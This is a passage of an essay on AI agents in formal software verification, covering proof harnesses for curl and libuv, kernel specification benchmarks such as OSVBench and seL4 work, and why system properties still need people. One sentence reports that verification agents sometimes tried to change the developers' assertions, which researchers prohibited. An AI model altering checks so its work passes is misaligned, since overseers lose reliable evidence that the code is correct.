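For a single function, E also includes the rest of the program. To check one function of a large project, engineers write a proof harness, which sets up arbitrary inputs and replaces the function's dependencies with simple models. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-6 Luna that wrote harnesses for functions in curl, a data-transfer program of 630,000 lines, and in the library libuv. Each model must allow everything the real code can do. In one small example from the paper, a called function normally returns a non-negative number but returns a negative one for the lowest possible input, much like `abs` without its precondition. If the model left out this case, verification would miss a real error. The system therefore checks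 each model against the real code, and also checks for false alarms caused by models that allow too much.

With these harnesses, CBMC found all three historical assertion violations in the October 2026 study. For the corrected versions, it proved the libuv function safe and reached no verdict on the two curl functions. The developers' own assertions served as the specification, but the libuv assertion wrongly rejected a valid Unicode character. The researchers prohibited the agents from changing the assertions, which they sometimes tried to do. Shanmuganathan and colleagues leave open how to combine such local results into a guarantee for a whole system.

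A verification tool can avoid assumptions about callers by allowing every input. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes Autoharness, which calls each eligible function with arbitrary inputs. Autoharness reached about ten times as much of the library as handwritten contracts, whose growth had levelled off around October 2025. However, a function with an unstated precondition will fail the check even if every caller respects it.

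### Specifications for operating systems

Hyperkernel, a small verified kernel with 50 system calls, clearly separates contracts from system properties. Experts wrote two specifications for it. The first describes each system call by a condition and a new state. If the condition holds, the kernel moves to that state, and otherwise its state doesn't change. The second lists properties of the whole kernel. For example, the number of children recorded for a process must equal the number of processes that name it as their parent. The solver Z3 proves that the code matches the first specification, and then that the first specification implies the second.

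In *OSVBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write the descriptions of the calls. The benchmark's 245 tasks consist of five versions of each of 49 system calls, and most of the versions have bugs in the code. People supplied the kernel-wide properties, the assumptions about the hardware, an English explanation of each call and five worked examples. In April 2025, the best model, Doubao-1.5-pro, succeeded on 55.1% of the tasks. Without the examples, every model scored zero. Li and colleagues deliberately did not ask the models to write the kernel-wide properties. If those properties contained an error, a successful proof would not show that the kernel was correct.

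A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much better. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, May 2026) reports that it succeeded on 74.7% of the tasks with the same kind of prompt, and on 96.7% with an additional 519-line guide. The guide explains, for instance, that one kind of memory table stores addresses differently from another. Chang and Li derived its rules from the experts' specifications of the same kernel. The higher score therefore shows how well a model can apply the conventions of a kernel that experts have already specified. The lower score better indicates how a model would do on a new kernel, although it still depends on the English explanations and worked examples.

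Eight tasks still failed with the guide, and five of them were versions of a single call, which releases a table of hardware interrupts. If failures were independent, a model with a 96.7% success rate would specify all 49 calls correctly about 20% of the time (0.967⁴⁹ ≈ 0.20). In these results it never would, because that one call failed in every version. Clustered errors leave many separate programs free of mistakes, as with SpecAgent, but one very hard part can make every attempt at a single system fail. But an expert who knew which part was hard could write its specification by hand and leave most of the others to the model.

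Work on seL4 has mostly left the specification to people. The system built by He and colleagues combines small fine-tuned models with conventional proof tools, and they report that it proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. A typical theorem states that swapping two access rights leaves the kernel without dangling pointers. People wrote these statements, including the intermediate ones that divide a large proof into manageable steps, so the system did not have to find them. The same is true of the 849 tasks in *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025), which come from eight verified Rust systems.

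Proofs were by far the largest part of the work on seL4. Its simplest abstract specification has about 3,000 lines, compared with more than 100,000 lines of proof. Li and colleagues put the effort for the specification at seven person-months, about 3% of the roughly 20 person-years that He and colleagues give for the project. Models that could write only the proofs would therefore do most of the work on a similar project. People would still have to write the abstract specification, which these benchmarks don't test.

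### Whole systems specified by agents

No published case from 2026 seems to combine an AI-written specification of a complete system, a proof that the code satisfies it, and an independent check that the specification expresses what people wanted. Several projects have some of these elements.

The work closest in scope is *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents generated a complete operating system from about 8,000 lines of structured specification. The specification covers each module's behaviour, what modules may assume about one another, and the order of concurrent operations. The system boots and passes all 70 of its functional tests. But no verifier checks the specification against the code, and 70 tests can reveal little about rare interleavings or crashes.

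In another case, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, so a language model can find some faults that involve several parts of a program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the firm Runtime Verification welcome the result but argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof about a Lean model of the code applies to the real code only if the two match.

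A standard or a security definition can provide the missing reference point. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on OSS-Verify, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a cryptographic library in C with two AI-assisted proofs, one that the code satisfies a specification and one that the same specification is secure. Together, the proofs meet the condition that contracts imply a system property. However, zlib and libshrincs have unusually clear purposes, and few parts of a business application have a standard like RFC 1950.

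### What better models could change

The best reply to these objections is that models are improving quickly, and most of the tests above used models that are no longer the strongest. On OSVBench, the best score with an ordinary prompt rose by almost 20 percentage points in about a year. Category Labs wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the fee proof that took people four weeks in 2025. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that a model's mistakes do little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. He expects verification to become much cheaper and the specification to become the main difficulty.

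Better models could plausibly prove every contract and make each one strong enough for its callers. When they fall short, a proof fails, and an agent can work from that failure. The same is true of the rule for the shared balance, the crash conditions and the many intermediate lemmas in a project like seL4. Once someone has stated the system property, a verifier can reject false lemmas, and the proof of the property will fail if the lemmas are too weak. More computing time should help with all of these.

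Finding system properties is different because no proof fails when one is missing. A good model would probably suggest that deposits shouldn't disappear and that users shouldn't see one another's passwords, and it could read the relevant standards. But someone has to decide whether a manager may read an employee's messages, or how much recent work a system may lose in a crash. A model can generate questions about these decisions, and the questions will presumably improve as models do.

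Agents can rely less on assumptions about the environment by writing broader harnesses and by verifying the runtime, the compiler or the operating system underneath a program. OSS-Verify already does the latter by working on machine code. Each step replaces one assumption with another at a lower level, down to the physical device. Some disks, for example, report that they have saved data while it is still in a temporary cache, and no analysis of a file system's code can show whether a particular disk does this.
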